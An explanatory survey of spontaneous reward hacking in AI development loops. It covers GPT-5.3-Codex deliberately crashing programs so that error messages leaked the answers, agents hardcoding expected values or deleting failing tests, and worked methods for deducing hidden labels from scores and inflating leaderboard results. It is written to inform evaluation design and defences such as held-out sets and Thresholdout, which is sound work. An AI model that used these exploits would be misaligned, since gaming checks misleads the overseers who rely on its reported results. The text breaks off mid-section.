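# Spontaneous Reward Hacking in AI Development Loops

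## Development loops, their scores, and what "spontaneous" means

Developers increasingly use AI systems to improve other AI systems. In a development loop, a language model writes a program, a prompt or a training recipe, an automatic procedure scores the result, and the model revises its work based on the score. The cycle repeats, sometimes for five rounds and sometimes unattended for a day.

The score in such a loop stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a program really works or whether a legal review catches the bad clauses. Reward hacking raises the score by exploiting how it is produced, without a matching improvement in what it stands for. Researchers can induce it deliberately by telling a model to look for weak points in the grading or by training it to cheat. Reward hacking is spontaneous when it happens without either. In one case, a model deliberately wrote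 a program that crashed because the error messages revealed the correct answers.

### The parts of a loop

In a small, invented example, a legal department wants a language model to read contract clauses and flag the ones that break company policy. A lawyer has marked ten clauses as acceptable or not. A second language model gets five attempts at rewriting the first model's prompt, the written instructions that accompany every clause. The first model itself doesn't change.

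| Prompt | Change | Correct out of ten | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 5 | starting point |
| Rewrite 1 | lists the policy's rules | 7 | yes |
| Rewrite 2 | asks for a one-word answer | 6 | no |
| Rewrite 3 | asks for the offending words before the verdict | 7 | yes |
| Rewrite 4 | adds a worked example | 8 | yes |
| Rewrite 5 | treats any clause that mentions Ohio as a breach | 9 | yes |

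The rewriting model is the proposer, which writes each new version. The prompt is the candidate, the thing being improved. The scorer grades each candidate, here by a simple comparison with the lawyer's marks, which are the ground truth. Other loops use unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should), a simulator, or a judging model (a language model that reads an answer and grades it).

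Feedback is what the proposer gets back from the scorer. It might be a score such as "7 of 10", a list of the clauses that the prompt got wrong, or the full text of every answer. Richer feedback makes honest improvement easier, but it also widens the leak channels, the routes by which information about the ground truth can reach the proposer or the candidate. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model has to build an agent, a program in which a language model works through a job step by step with tools. After each submission, the model learns the submission's overall accuracy and which problems it got right. The correct answers stay in a separate software container.

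The selection rule determines which candidates the loop keeps. The legal department keeps a new prompt if it scores at least as well as the old one, which is why rewrite 3 got through on a tie. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on months of prompt loops in contract and compliance review, describes the same rule, applied only after a patch has passed mechanical checks and then a model's review. Evolutionary searches keep a population of candidates and generate new ones from the better ones.

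The department's loop has a budget of five rewrites and sixty gradings, including those of the original prompt. Lu and colleagues allow 12 hours for three of their task families and 24 for the other two, and cap calls to the underlying model. A loop's budget affects its optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the loop favours higher scores. This pressure grows with the number of attempts, the strictness of selection and the difficulty of raising the score honestly.

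The lawyer's ten clauses are the development set, the problems the loop uses to score candidates as it runs. A careful department would also keep a held-out test set of twenty more marked clauses that no part of the loop touches, and use it once, at the end. Suppose the final prompt scores 90% on the development set but only 65% on the held-out set, or 13 of 20. The Ohio rule is probably the cause, since it happened to fit a clause or two among the ten. Held-out sets only help if they are big enough. On Wahi's largest suite, 100 cases split 81 to 19, one round of optimisation raised the development score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5, which is decent evidence of real improvement. Most of the other suites had four to eight held-out cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points.

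### Where loops run, and what they change

Prompt optimisers such as GEPA do what the legal department's proposer did, but automatically and at greater length. In agent-building loops, the proposer is a meta-agent, an agent whose task is to build and improve another agent. Lu and colleagues tested meta-agents in mathematics, science questions, competitive programming, software repair and work at a computer terminal, and only 5 of 39 pairings of model and task beat the average of the human-built baseline. Evolutionary code search uses language models to propose and refine algorithms, as in AlphaEvolve, and the Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to the coding agent itself. In automated research, an agent runs machine-learning experiments or, as in the benchmark PostTrainBench, carries out the later stages of another model's training.

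All of these can leave the proposer's weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, unchanged. Reinforcement learning has to change them, because the candidate is the model itself. The model produces attempts, the scorer grades them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) built a miniature loop of this sort around an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file that holds the puzzle and another that holds the test, and it can edit both.

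In a loop that changes only text or code, whatever the loop has learned is stored in a file that a person can read, compare with earlier versions and roll back. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns against finding this too reassuring, since one added line can change a model's behaviour a great deal while a long addition does little. A bad instruction in a shared prompt also affects every later input. Wahi treats selection as a separate case, in which a system draws several answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. Selection changes neither weights nor text, but the scorer's mistakes still affect which answer is returned.

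Where an exploit comes from depends on whether the proposer's weights change during the loop. A proposer with fixed weights has habits from earlier training, and the loop gives it an opportunity to act on them. If the loop uses reinforcement learning, the proposer can learn new habits during the loop.

### What reward hacking means

The proxy score is the number that the loop optimises. The true objective is the quality that the developers want, which they measure separately, if at all. For the legal department, the proxy score is the count out of ten, and the true objective is a sound reading of every contract it will ever receive. Nobody can compute the true objective, so Wahi's framework treats true reward as an idealisation that independent tests or expert review can only approximate.

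Discussions of reward hacking in AI safety usually start with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues. In their example, a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it may simply close its eyes. For the robot, this is a strategy like any other. They argue that a formal objective tries to capture a designer's informal intent, but some solutions satisfy the objective without fulfilling the intent. They list Goodhart's law as one cause, which holds that a metric stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a robot whose reward rises with its use of bleach might pour bleach down the drain. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later separated reward gaming, where the reward function itself gives credit for unwanted behaviour, from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward.

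Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let a policy, written π, be a complete way of behaving. Let J₁(π) be the reward that it can expect under the proxy and J₂(π) the reward it can expect under the true objective. The two measures form a hackable pair if some policies π and π′ exist for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

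Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy omits the kitchen.

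The definition is strict, and it describes a pair of measures rather than an event. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, the only safe proxies are a constant one, which is useless, and one that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition clearly too restrictive and proposes instead that hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy pushes the true reward below a set threshold.

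For single runs, Khalifa and colleagues count a hack whenever a run passes the test file (proxy reward 1) but fails the original puzzle (true reward 0). This works because the arithmetic is easy to check. Development loops need a slightly broader definition, because an exploit can raise the score without changing quality. In one of Wahi's production loops, the proposer padded every explanation with the judging model's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at finding defects did not change. The inequality above does not cover this case, because J₂ never fell. It is still reward hacking, because the padding raised the proxy score by exploiting how the judge computes it, with no matching gain in the true objective. A loop can arrive at such an exploit just by keeping the versions that score well, even if nothing in it understands the flaw.

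### When a hack counts as spontaneous

A hack is spontaneous if no one instructed the model to seek exploits or deliberately trained it to do so.

When Lu and colleagues directly told coding agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation, frontier models refused in almost every attempt. The violations recorded in the study came from agents given an ordinary building task.

The training condition excludes hacks that someone deliberately trained a model to perform, but not hacks that training caused by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini as training material and, following common practice, kept those that passed the test file. About 1.2% of the kept examples were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the check or hardcoded a pass when it could not find a solution. After training on this material and then reinforcement learning,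 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in more than 96% of the final evaluation. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The training caused the cheating, but nobody intended it, so it counts as spontaneous. In a further experiment, the same researchers deliberately swapped in cheating examples to make up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. Hacks by those models do not count as spontaneous, though they help show that the proportion matters. Outsiders cannot inspect how companies train commercial models, so applying the condition to those models means presuming that no developer wants a model that cheats.

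Even among spontaneous hacks, it matters how much the experimenters arranged. At one end are ordinary runs, in which they changed nothing to invite a hack. In Lu and colleagues' main results, an auditing agent flagged five runs out of an implied 117 (39 pairings with three runs each). All five were failed attempts, since the answers stayed isolated and no flagged run inflated its test score.

Other experiments make the task unusually hard. Lu and colleagues withheld the access key that the new agent needed to call its language model, and seven of eight runs broke the rules. Keys also expire in ordinary loops, so the setting is less artificial than it sounds. *Breaking Bad* (2026) uses runs from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict each other. No honest solution exists, so every pass is a hack. Models often delete the failing test or hardcode the function, although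 the instructions discourage it. Difficulty also varies naturally between tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty coding tasks and found that more of the models tended to attempt hacks on tasks at the edge of their ability.

At the far end, experimenters plant the loophole themselves. *BAITBENCH* (2026) puts optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. The share ranged from 16.3% on a task with no real signal to learn, to 82.5% on the task family most prone to reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hides the solution to the word game Wordle where models can reach it, and models often needed several games to find it. These results show what models do when a loophole exists, but give little indication of how often ordinary loops contain one. Results also vary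 by model. On the tool-use tasks of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Overfitting, contamination and faulty tests

A score can also diverge from quality for reasons other than reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats contaminated benchmarks, weak benchmarks and reward hacking as related mismatches between a proxy and its target. It adds that a gap between score and quality does not by itself identify the mechanism, which is why borderline cases are worth examining.

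A candidate overfits when it fits accidental features of the development set, as the Ohio rule did. Wahi reports a borderline instance from the tuning of a judging model that rates code. The model's ratings matched the reference scores exactly 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Wahi classifies this as reward hacking. Overfitting seems the better label, because the matches on the 15 were real but didn't carry over. Part of the drop may come from the reference scores, since human engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a calibrated model scored the rest. A held-out set exposes overfitting, but it would probably not have exposed the padded explanations, because the same judge would have graded the held-out cases and favored the same vocabulary.

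With contamination, a model learns the answers from its training data, before any loop begins. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that OpenAI found three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could recite from memory some of the original fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. Recalling a fix doesn't exploit the scorer, but it makes the score just as unreliable. On the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This is closer to hacking because the models got the answers during the run, through a leak channel. But programmers read commit histories every day, and whether the copying breaks a rule depends on what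 the task allowed. *Coding or Cheating?* faced the same difficulty when its package-scanning pattern appeared for every model on one task, and concluded that it was more reasonable to read this as ordinary engineering.

Faulty tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% of which had tests with this flaw. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

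A faulty test in a loop can produce something that looks like reward hacking. A bug in one of Wahi's data pipelines changed some "violation" labels to "no violation", so an agreement missing its mandatory tax clauses counted as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission and was marked wrong. The proposer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised agreement with the labels but made the reviews worse. This case fits the formula of Skalse and colleagues. It differs from reward hacking because the candidate gave the answer the scorer was set up to reward, and that answer was wrong, whereas a hack earns credit for work that nobody did. A faulty test and a hack can also occur in the same task, as in ImpossibleBench, where contradictory tests reject every honest solution and models then delete the tests.

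## How error messages gave a model the answers

GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, crashed its own program to get at the answers in the Meta-Agent Challenge. Lu and colleagues had designed the challenge to keep the answers away from the model.

### The task and its safeguards

The proposer writes a program that gets its answers from another language model. That model is Qwen3-8B for mathematics, science and competitive programming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for software repair and terminal work. The proposer decides how the program prompts the model, how many answers it samples and which tools it offers. The best programs for the reasoning tasks were fairly simple, and most of them sampled many answers in parallel and took a majority vote.

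Each task family has one set of questions for development and another for the final test.

| Task family | Time | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12 hours | 60 problems, AIME 2022–2023 | 60 problems, AIME 2024–2025 |
| Science | 12 hours | 591 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 questions from GPQA Diamond |
| Competitive programming | 12 hours | 732 LiveCodeBench problems | 323 LiveCodeBench problems |
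| Software repair | 24 hours | 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 250 other SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Terminal work | 24 hours | Terminal-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are separate sets of very hard questions, so in science the proposer practises on one set and is tested on the other.

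The proposer works in one container, a closed-off software environment, and the answers stay in a second. To test a draft, the proposer submits its program to an evaluation service in the second container. The service runs the program on the development questions and returns the scores. A proxy in the second container counts every language model call against the quota. The service can also run programs on the test questions, but only for a caller with a secret code, which the proposer's container receives after development time runs out.

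### The deliberate crash

These safeguards separated the proposer from the answers, but not the proposer's program, which the service ran in the container that held the answers. According to the published interface, the program should have received only a number and the text of each question. In the case Lu and colleagues describe, from the science family, the record the program received also contained the correct letter.

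GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that converted one entire question record to text and then stopped with an error whose message was that text. The service caught the error and sent the message back to the proposer, along with the traceback (the list of program steps that led to the failure). The reply therefore contained the question and its answer.

The model then automated the trick by generating one version of the program for each question number, submitting each in turn, and reading the answer out of the reply. This gave it all 591 development questions with their correct answers. In the published reconstruction, each program crashes before it calls Qwen3-8B, so the extraction would not have used any of the quota for model calls.

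The answers leaked only because the candidate program could access them and the service returned error text without filtering it. If the record had contained only the question, the crash would have returned only what the proposer already had. If the service had reported only that the program failed, the message would not have contained the answer, although a proposer can sometimes work out labels from scores alone over many attempts. Both faults are easy to introduce for good reasons. Passing on a whole record is simpler than trimming it, and early drafts of a program usually crash by accident, so a proposer that never sees the traceback will waste hours on trivial bugs.

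Of the two, leaving the answers within reach looks more serious. If the record looked as Lu and colleagues print it, a program could have copied the answer from its input and returned it as a prediction, getting a perfect development score without crashing. They don't report whether GPT-5.3-Codex tried this, or what it did with the 591 answers. Extracting the answers is not strictly reward hacking, because a crashed program scores nothing. It becomes reward hacking when a later candidate returns the stored answers. A proposer could also use them to grade its own drafts without waiting for the service, which runs only one evaluation at a time. That would still break the separation between the containers, but it might produce a better program.

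The answers the model took from the error messages did not help it on the final test, which had different questions. Lu and colleagues correctly take this as support for held-out evaluation, but a loop that chose its winner by the development score would not have had this protection.

Error text can also leak answers in ordinary training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a language model by reinforcement learning in 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own scorer. They audited the logs every one to three days and found that 60 of the environments gave the model the correct answer, the grading rubric, or the names of hidden tests. These leaks were most often in feedback text, metadata attached to tool output, or exception messages shown so that agents could retry. In a set of software tasks called SWE-rebench V2, every failed submission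 returned the names of the hidden tests and whether each had passed.

All 60 environments leaked information, but the model did not necessarily use the leak in each one. A test's name also reveals much less than an answer does. Still, the developers had audited these environments before training began, and Zarov and colleagues report that many kinds of flaw were first found through the model's behaviour rather than code review. They conclude that "every model-visible channel is a leak channel".

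### Five flagged runs in 117

The 117 runs came from seven models on the three reasoning families and nine models on software repair and terminal work. After each run, an auditing agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 read the finished program, the logs and the session transcript, then judged the run clean, suspicious or cheating. The agent's instructions list eight kinds of cheating, including hardcoded answers, calls to a forbidden model, systematic guessing through the evaluation service, and tampering with the scorer.

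The five runs the auditor flagged make up 4.3% of the total. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, even if the auditor made no mistakes. Lu and colleagues left all five in the averages because none had gained from its exploit. Some of these runs scored very badly.

| Model and task family | Flagged run | The model's other two runs |
|---|---|---|
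| GPT-5.3-Codex, mathematics | 0.017 | 0.250 and 0.383 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software repair | 0.060 | 0.412 and 0.408 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, terminal work | 0.135 | 0.202 and 0.202 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software repair | 0.468 | 0.464 and 0.248 |

The mathematics run solved one problem out of sixty. The low scores could mean that the proposer neglected the program to work on an exploit, or that it turned to an exploit because the program was going badly, but they aren't enough to tell which. Gemini's flagged run was narrowly the best of its three, so cheating runs were not always weak.

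It isn't clear whether the crash leak is one of the five. Lu and colleagues introduce it as an example of what their auditor found in ordinary development runs, which suggests that it is. But they also write that they observed it during the benchmark's development, so they may have fixed the fault before the scored runs. In that case, the 4.3% rate describes a benchmark after at least one repair and leaves out the most striking exploit in the study. If the leak was among the five, the separation between containers failed to protect the development answers in the final version too, and only the test answers stayed safe.

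The rate also depends on the auditor. Lu and colleagues checked it against a human annotator on eight runs, and the two agreed every time. But seven of the eight runs did break the rules, so an auditor that flagged every run would have agreed seven times. The check is therefore some evidence that the auditor recognises blatant violations, but little evidence of how often it misses subtle ones or flags honest runs when most runs are clean.

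### Whether pressure induced the hacking

Lu and colleagues claim in the heading for this result that high optimisation pressure "induces spontaneous reward hacking". In the abstract they write that pressure "surfaces" such behaviour, a milder claim that fits their evidence better.

The eight runs in the auditor check, which had no access key, are the best evidence for the stronger claim. Lu and colleagues call this condition zero-resource and turned to it after frontier models refused direct requests to cheat. The one run that followed the rules produced a valid program without the key.

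Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between seven in eight and five in 117. The missing key increased the pressure, but it also took away the normal way of doing the task, because a program whose job is to prompt a language model can't do much without access to one. Obvious workarounds, such as finding another key or running a local model, were forbidden. An agent may also treat a missing key as a fault in its set-up and look for a replacement, much as it would install a missing software package. Lu and colleagues don't name the models or task families in the eight runs, so the mix may also have differed from that of the main experiment.

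No other part of the study deliberately varies pressure. A direct test would keep the model, task and tools the same, change the time limit or difficulty step by step, and check whether the share of flagged runs rose. Lu and colleagues recorded six features of each run, including its length and how often it called the evaluation service, but they related these to the final score and not to the auditor's verdicts. With only five flagged runs, relating them to the verdicts would have shown little.

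The main results are mixed on whether pressure leads to exploits. The three GPT-5.3-Codex runs in the table finished before their time was up, which counts against a looming deadline as the cause. The auditor flagged no runs by open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although some of these models did very poorly. MiniMax-M2.7 averaged 0.4% on software repair and Kimi-K2.5 averaged 2.7% on competitive programming. If difficulty alone led to exploits, some should have appeared in those runs. Difficulty may have given these models a reason to cheat, but they lacked the skill to find a way, in which case pressure matters only for models that are capable enough. *Coding or Cheating?* found more attempted hacks on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which is some evidence for this explanation.

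Ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation, at least in mathematics. The proposer's instructions for mathematics, which Lu and colleagues print, forbid hardcoding development data and specify that the final test uses different problems. A proposer that stored development answers there would have broken an explicit rule without improving its final score. However, the printed rules don't mention extracting answers from an error message. They also cover only mathematics, while the crash leak happened in science, whose instructions Lu and colleagues don't print.

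If the science instructions were similar, GPT-5.3-Codex collected 591 answers after reading that they would not help on the final test. It may have been trying to raise the score it could see, regardless of the instructions about the score that counted. Or it may have been gathering labels to check its drafts. Knowing how it used the answers would help to settle this, but the published case ends once it has them.

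### Test failures that print the expected value

Most leaks through error messages happen without the model deliberately causing a crash. In an invented example, a model is writing a function that calculates delivery charges. A test for a three-kilogram parcel to an island address fails with the message "expected 14.25, received 12.00". The model can find out that island deliveries carry a surcharge and add it for every island parcel, or it can add a line that returns 14.25 for any three-kilogram parcel to an island. Both versions pass the test, but only the first would charge the right amount for a four-kilogram island parcel.

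Ordinary loops supply this information on purpose. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of how AI agents build websites, describes a typical retry step. When an agent fails a task, the raw test output can run to thousands of lines, so the loop strips out colour codes, repeated messages and internal traces, and cuts the rest to 3,000 characters. This usually leaves 5 to 15 lines for each failing test, with the expected value, the received value and the line of the test file. The filtering is sensible, and a human programmer would want the same lines, but the better it works, the larger the share of the remaining text that consists of answers.

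Withholding tests doesn't help if the agent can still run them repeatedly and see the full output, because that makes them part of the development set. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that has agents rebuild an existing application from a fixed record of its inputs and outputs, with some tests withheld. Re-running a withheld test could reveal its expected answer through the output of the failing check. Fawcett first reported that this gap was closed, then published a correction in October 2026. The fix had supplied missing content, but agents still ran the withheld tests two to five times afterwards. The study is small and the work of one person, though the correction makes this part of it more believable.

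A leaked value doesn't prove that an agent copied it, but models do sometimes hardcode expected values. While evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic noticed that the model occasionally passed tests by returning the expected values directly, typically after several failed attempts at a general solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists code written around expected strings and sample inputs among the behaviours seen in coding agents. In such cases, it is usually unclear where the value came from, because an agent can often read the test file as well as the failure message.

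*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) documents a case where the value does trace back to feedback. The task called for a hash, a string of characters that a fixed procedure computes from some input. Partial feedback from the verifier, the program that checks the work, had revealed how the expected hash began. The agent then computed a chain of hashes using a made-up salt, an extra value mixed into the input, and the result began with the right characters. Nothing in the task justified that salt. The agent never typed in the expected output, but used a salt that happened to produce the revealed characters, which is harder to spot in the finished code than plain hardcoding.

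The same study describes an agent that downloaded the original test file from a public website, after which the expected values appeared in its code. That code might look much like code fitted to failure messages, and only the session record shows how the agent got the values. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, starts from the code and compares every number and piece of text that the agent added with those in the tests. A person then judges each match, because a zero or a standard error message will often match innocently, while an exact checksum rarely does. The method treats the session history, such as a string of failed runs followed by a sudden small special-case edit, as supporting evidence only, because an honest fix for an awkward edge case can produce the same history.

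## How scores alone can reveal hidden answers

Even if Lu and colleagues had removed every answer from the error messages, GPT-5.3-Codex could still have worked the answers out, because the evaluation service also reported which questions each program got right. On a multiple-choice test, a few such reports are enough to reveal the whole answer key. Any useful score depends on the hidden answers, so it contains some information about them. How much a proposer can learn depends on how detailed the score is and how many scores it can get.

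### Marks for each question

Suppose each question has four options and the scorer marks every answer right or wrong. The proposer submits a program that always answers A, then one that always answers B, then one that always answers C. If one of these programs gets a question right, the proposer knows the answer to that question, and if all three get it wrong, the answer must be D. Three submissions reveal the whole key, however many questions there are, because each submission tests all of them at once.

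Finding the answers this way generally takes one submission fewer than the largest number of options on any question. If every science question had four options, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed three submissions instead of 591.

The mathematics problems are better protected, because each has 1,000 possible answers. The same trick takes 999 submissions, or one every 43 seconds for the full twelve hours, and Lu and colleagues' auditor looks for such systematic guessing. If the answers were evenly spread, the first hundred submissions would find about 6 of the 60. A proposer can do better by sampling many answers from Qwen3-8B. If it gets at most five different answers for each problem, five submissions will show which is correct, if any is.

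### A single overall score

Reporting only the overall accuracy slows the proposer but doesn't stop it from finding the answers. The proposer can submit a set of answers, change one and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. On a test of 1,000 yes/no questions, this reveals the full answer key in 1,000 submissions, as long as the reported accuracy is precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

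Some scores reveal hidden answers in fewer submissions. Log loss, a common score for forecasts, penalises a forecast more heavily the less probability it gave to the correct answer. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes how contestants on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, can deduce hidden labels from log loss scores. In a hypothetical case, a contestant gives a probability of 50% on all but four questions, which adds the same penalty whichever answer is right. On the other four, the contestant picks probabilities so that a correct answer of "yes" lowers the total by one, two, four and eight units respectively, compared with a "no". Each of the sixteen possible combinations of answers then produces a different total, so a single submission reveals four labels.

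A proposer can also raise its score without learning any single answer for certain. Take the same 1,000 yes/no questions, and assume nothing in them predicts the answers, so no method can really do better than 50%. The proposer writes 100 programs that answer arbitrarily but consistently, for example by turning the text of the question into a number and answering yes if the number is even. It submits all 100 and gets back an accuracy for each. When a program scores under 50%, the proposer reverses all its answers, which turns 49% into 51%. The final program answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 programs. Its reported score is about 60%, but on new questions it is right only half the time.

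To see where the 60% comes from, let n be the number of questions and k the number of random programs. A random program's accuracy averages one half, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points here. After the reversals, every program scores at least one half. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the programs now beat one half by an average of

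$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

which is about 1.26 points. On any one question, each vote is therefore correct with a probability of about 51.26%. Count a correct vote as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The sum of k votes has a mean of k√(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation of about √k, and the majority is right when the sum is positive. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

$$\text{reported accuracy} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

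where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With k = 100 and n = 1,000, the square root is 0.252 and Φ is 0.60.

| Random programs submitted | Reported accuracy on the 1,000 questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |

Only the ratio of k to n matters, so a test ten times as long can withstand ten times as many programs. Accuracy on new questions stays at 50% because the proposer used only the labels of the first 1,000 questions to choose which programs to reverse. If the 60% were an ordinary test result, it would be more than six standard deviations above chance.

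When k is small compared with n, the formula simplifies to one half plus (1/π)√(k/n). This agrees with *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which proves that a very similar attack gains an amount of order √(k/n) with probability two-thirds. That attack discards the programs that score badly, whereas the version above reverses them. Discarding leaves about half the votes, and the same derivation then gives 57%.

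Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack on a leaderboard that scored submissions on 4,000 of 12,000 random labels. The final vote got a strongly inflated score on those 4,000 and performed at chance on the other 8,000. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the proof still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which introduces a much smaller error.

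A developer could do much the same thing without meaning to cheat, since keeping and combining high-scoring variants is ordinary practice. How much damage this does in real use is less clear. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues write in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that Kaggle's final scores often reveal significant overfitting to the reused test set. But Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they examined a real photo-quality contest with 3,600 leaderboard labels. They suggest that contestants who react only to clear improvements learn little about the labels. The contest also had only 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, about nine each, and the formula predicts almost no inflation from nine submissions. An automated loop can make hundreds of submissions and act on every small difference, so this contest is weak evidence that such loops are safe.

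### How many times a held-out set can be reused

Repeated scoring is much less of a problem if the developers fix all the candidates in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, implies that the chance of any of k scores being off by more than ε is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

If 100 candidates are fixed in advance and tested on 1,000 questions, there is a 95% chance that every score is within 6.4 points of its true value. For a million such candidates, the margin grows only to 9.4 points. The majority vote was off by about 10 points after 100 submissions because the proposer built it from the earlier scores. Statisticians call this kind of reuse adaptive because each choice can depend on earlier results. Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that the same thing can happen to a benchmark that a company uses internally to test improvements before deploying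 them.

Dwork and colleagues analysed the general case. An analyst can ask for the average, over n hidden examples, of any function with values between 0 and 1, and can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. A program's accuracy is one such average. The table below shows how the error grows, with logarithmic factors left out of the last row.

| How the analyst asks and the scorer answers | Error after k questions | Questions that n examples support |
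|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact averages | √(log k / n) | exponentially many in n |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages | √(k/n) | about n |
| Adaptive questions, averages with random noise added | k^(1/5) / n^(2/5) | about n² |

In an appendix, they give an example much like the majority vote, in which an analyst combines d random attributes according to the sign of each one's average. The result's true value is zero, but its measured value averages √(2d/(πn)), which also appears inside Φ above.

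Adding noise makes each answer less accurate, but it can provide differential privacy, which guarantees that changing any one example barely alters the probability of any output. If a label has almost no effect on the scores, they reveal almost nothing about it, and a program built from them can't fit the hidden labels closely. Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that can answer nearly exponentially many adaptive questions, but its running time is exponential in the dimension of the data. Later work showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can answer many more than n² adaptive questions, where n is the number of examples.

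*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) turned the idea into a scorer called Thresholdout. It compares a candidate's average on open training data with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns only the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise it returns the held-out average plus noise, and it stops answering after a fixed number of these noisy answers. Thresholdout can score a number of candidates exponential in n, provided that the number that overfit grows more slowly than n².

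The experimenters tested Thresholdout on 10,000 held-out examples with random labels and 10,000 random attributes. An analyst who reused an ordinary held-out set to choose 500 attributes got a reported accuracy of over 63%, when the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the experimenters' 4-point tolerance.

The theorem behind Thresholdout assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the population that the developers care about. It also assumes that each score is an average of bounded values and that the analyst can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm. A proposer that reads answers from a traceback breaks the last assumption. Competitions and many development loops also reveal the test questions and hide only the labels, but Blum and Hardt point out that the main 2014 method requires hiding both.

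Even when all the assumptions are true, the theorem guarantees only that the score will match the population average, so it doesn't protect against a judge that rewards padding.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With the theorem's constants, keeping 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence takes about 1.4 million held-out examples, even with the overfitting budget at its minimum of one. Thresholdout worked with far fewer in the simulation, but at settings looser than the proof allows, and Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's values for direct use. The theory is more useful for showing how error grows than for choosing the size of a test set. Blum and Hardt get better guarantees with the Ladder, a leaderboard that reports a score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

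### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which agents extracted labels from a scoring service without being asked to. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem in weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat responses was better.

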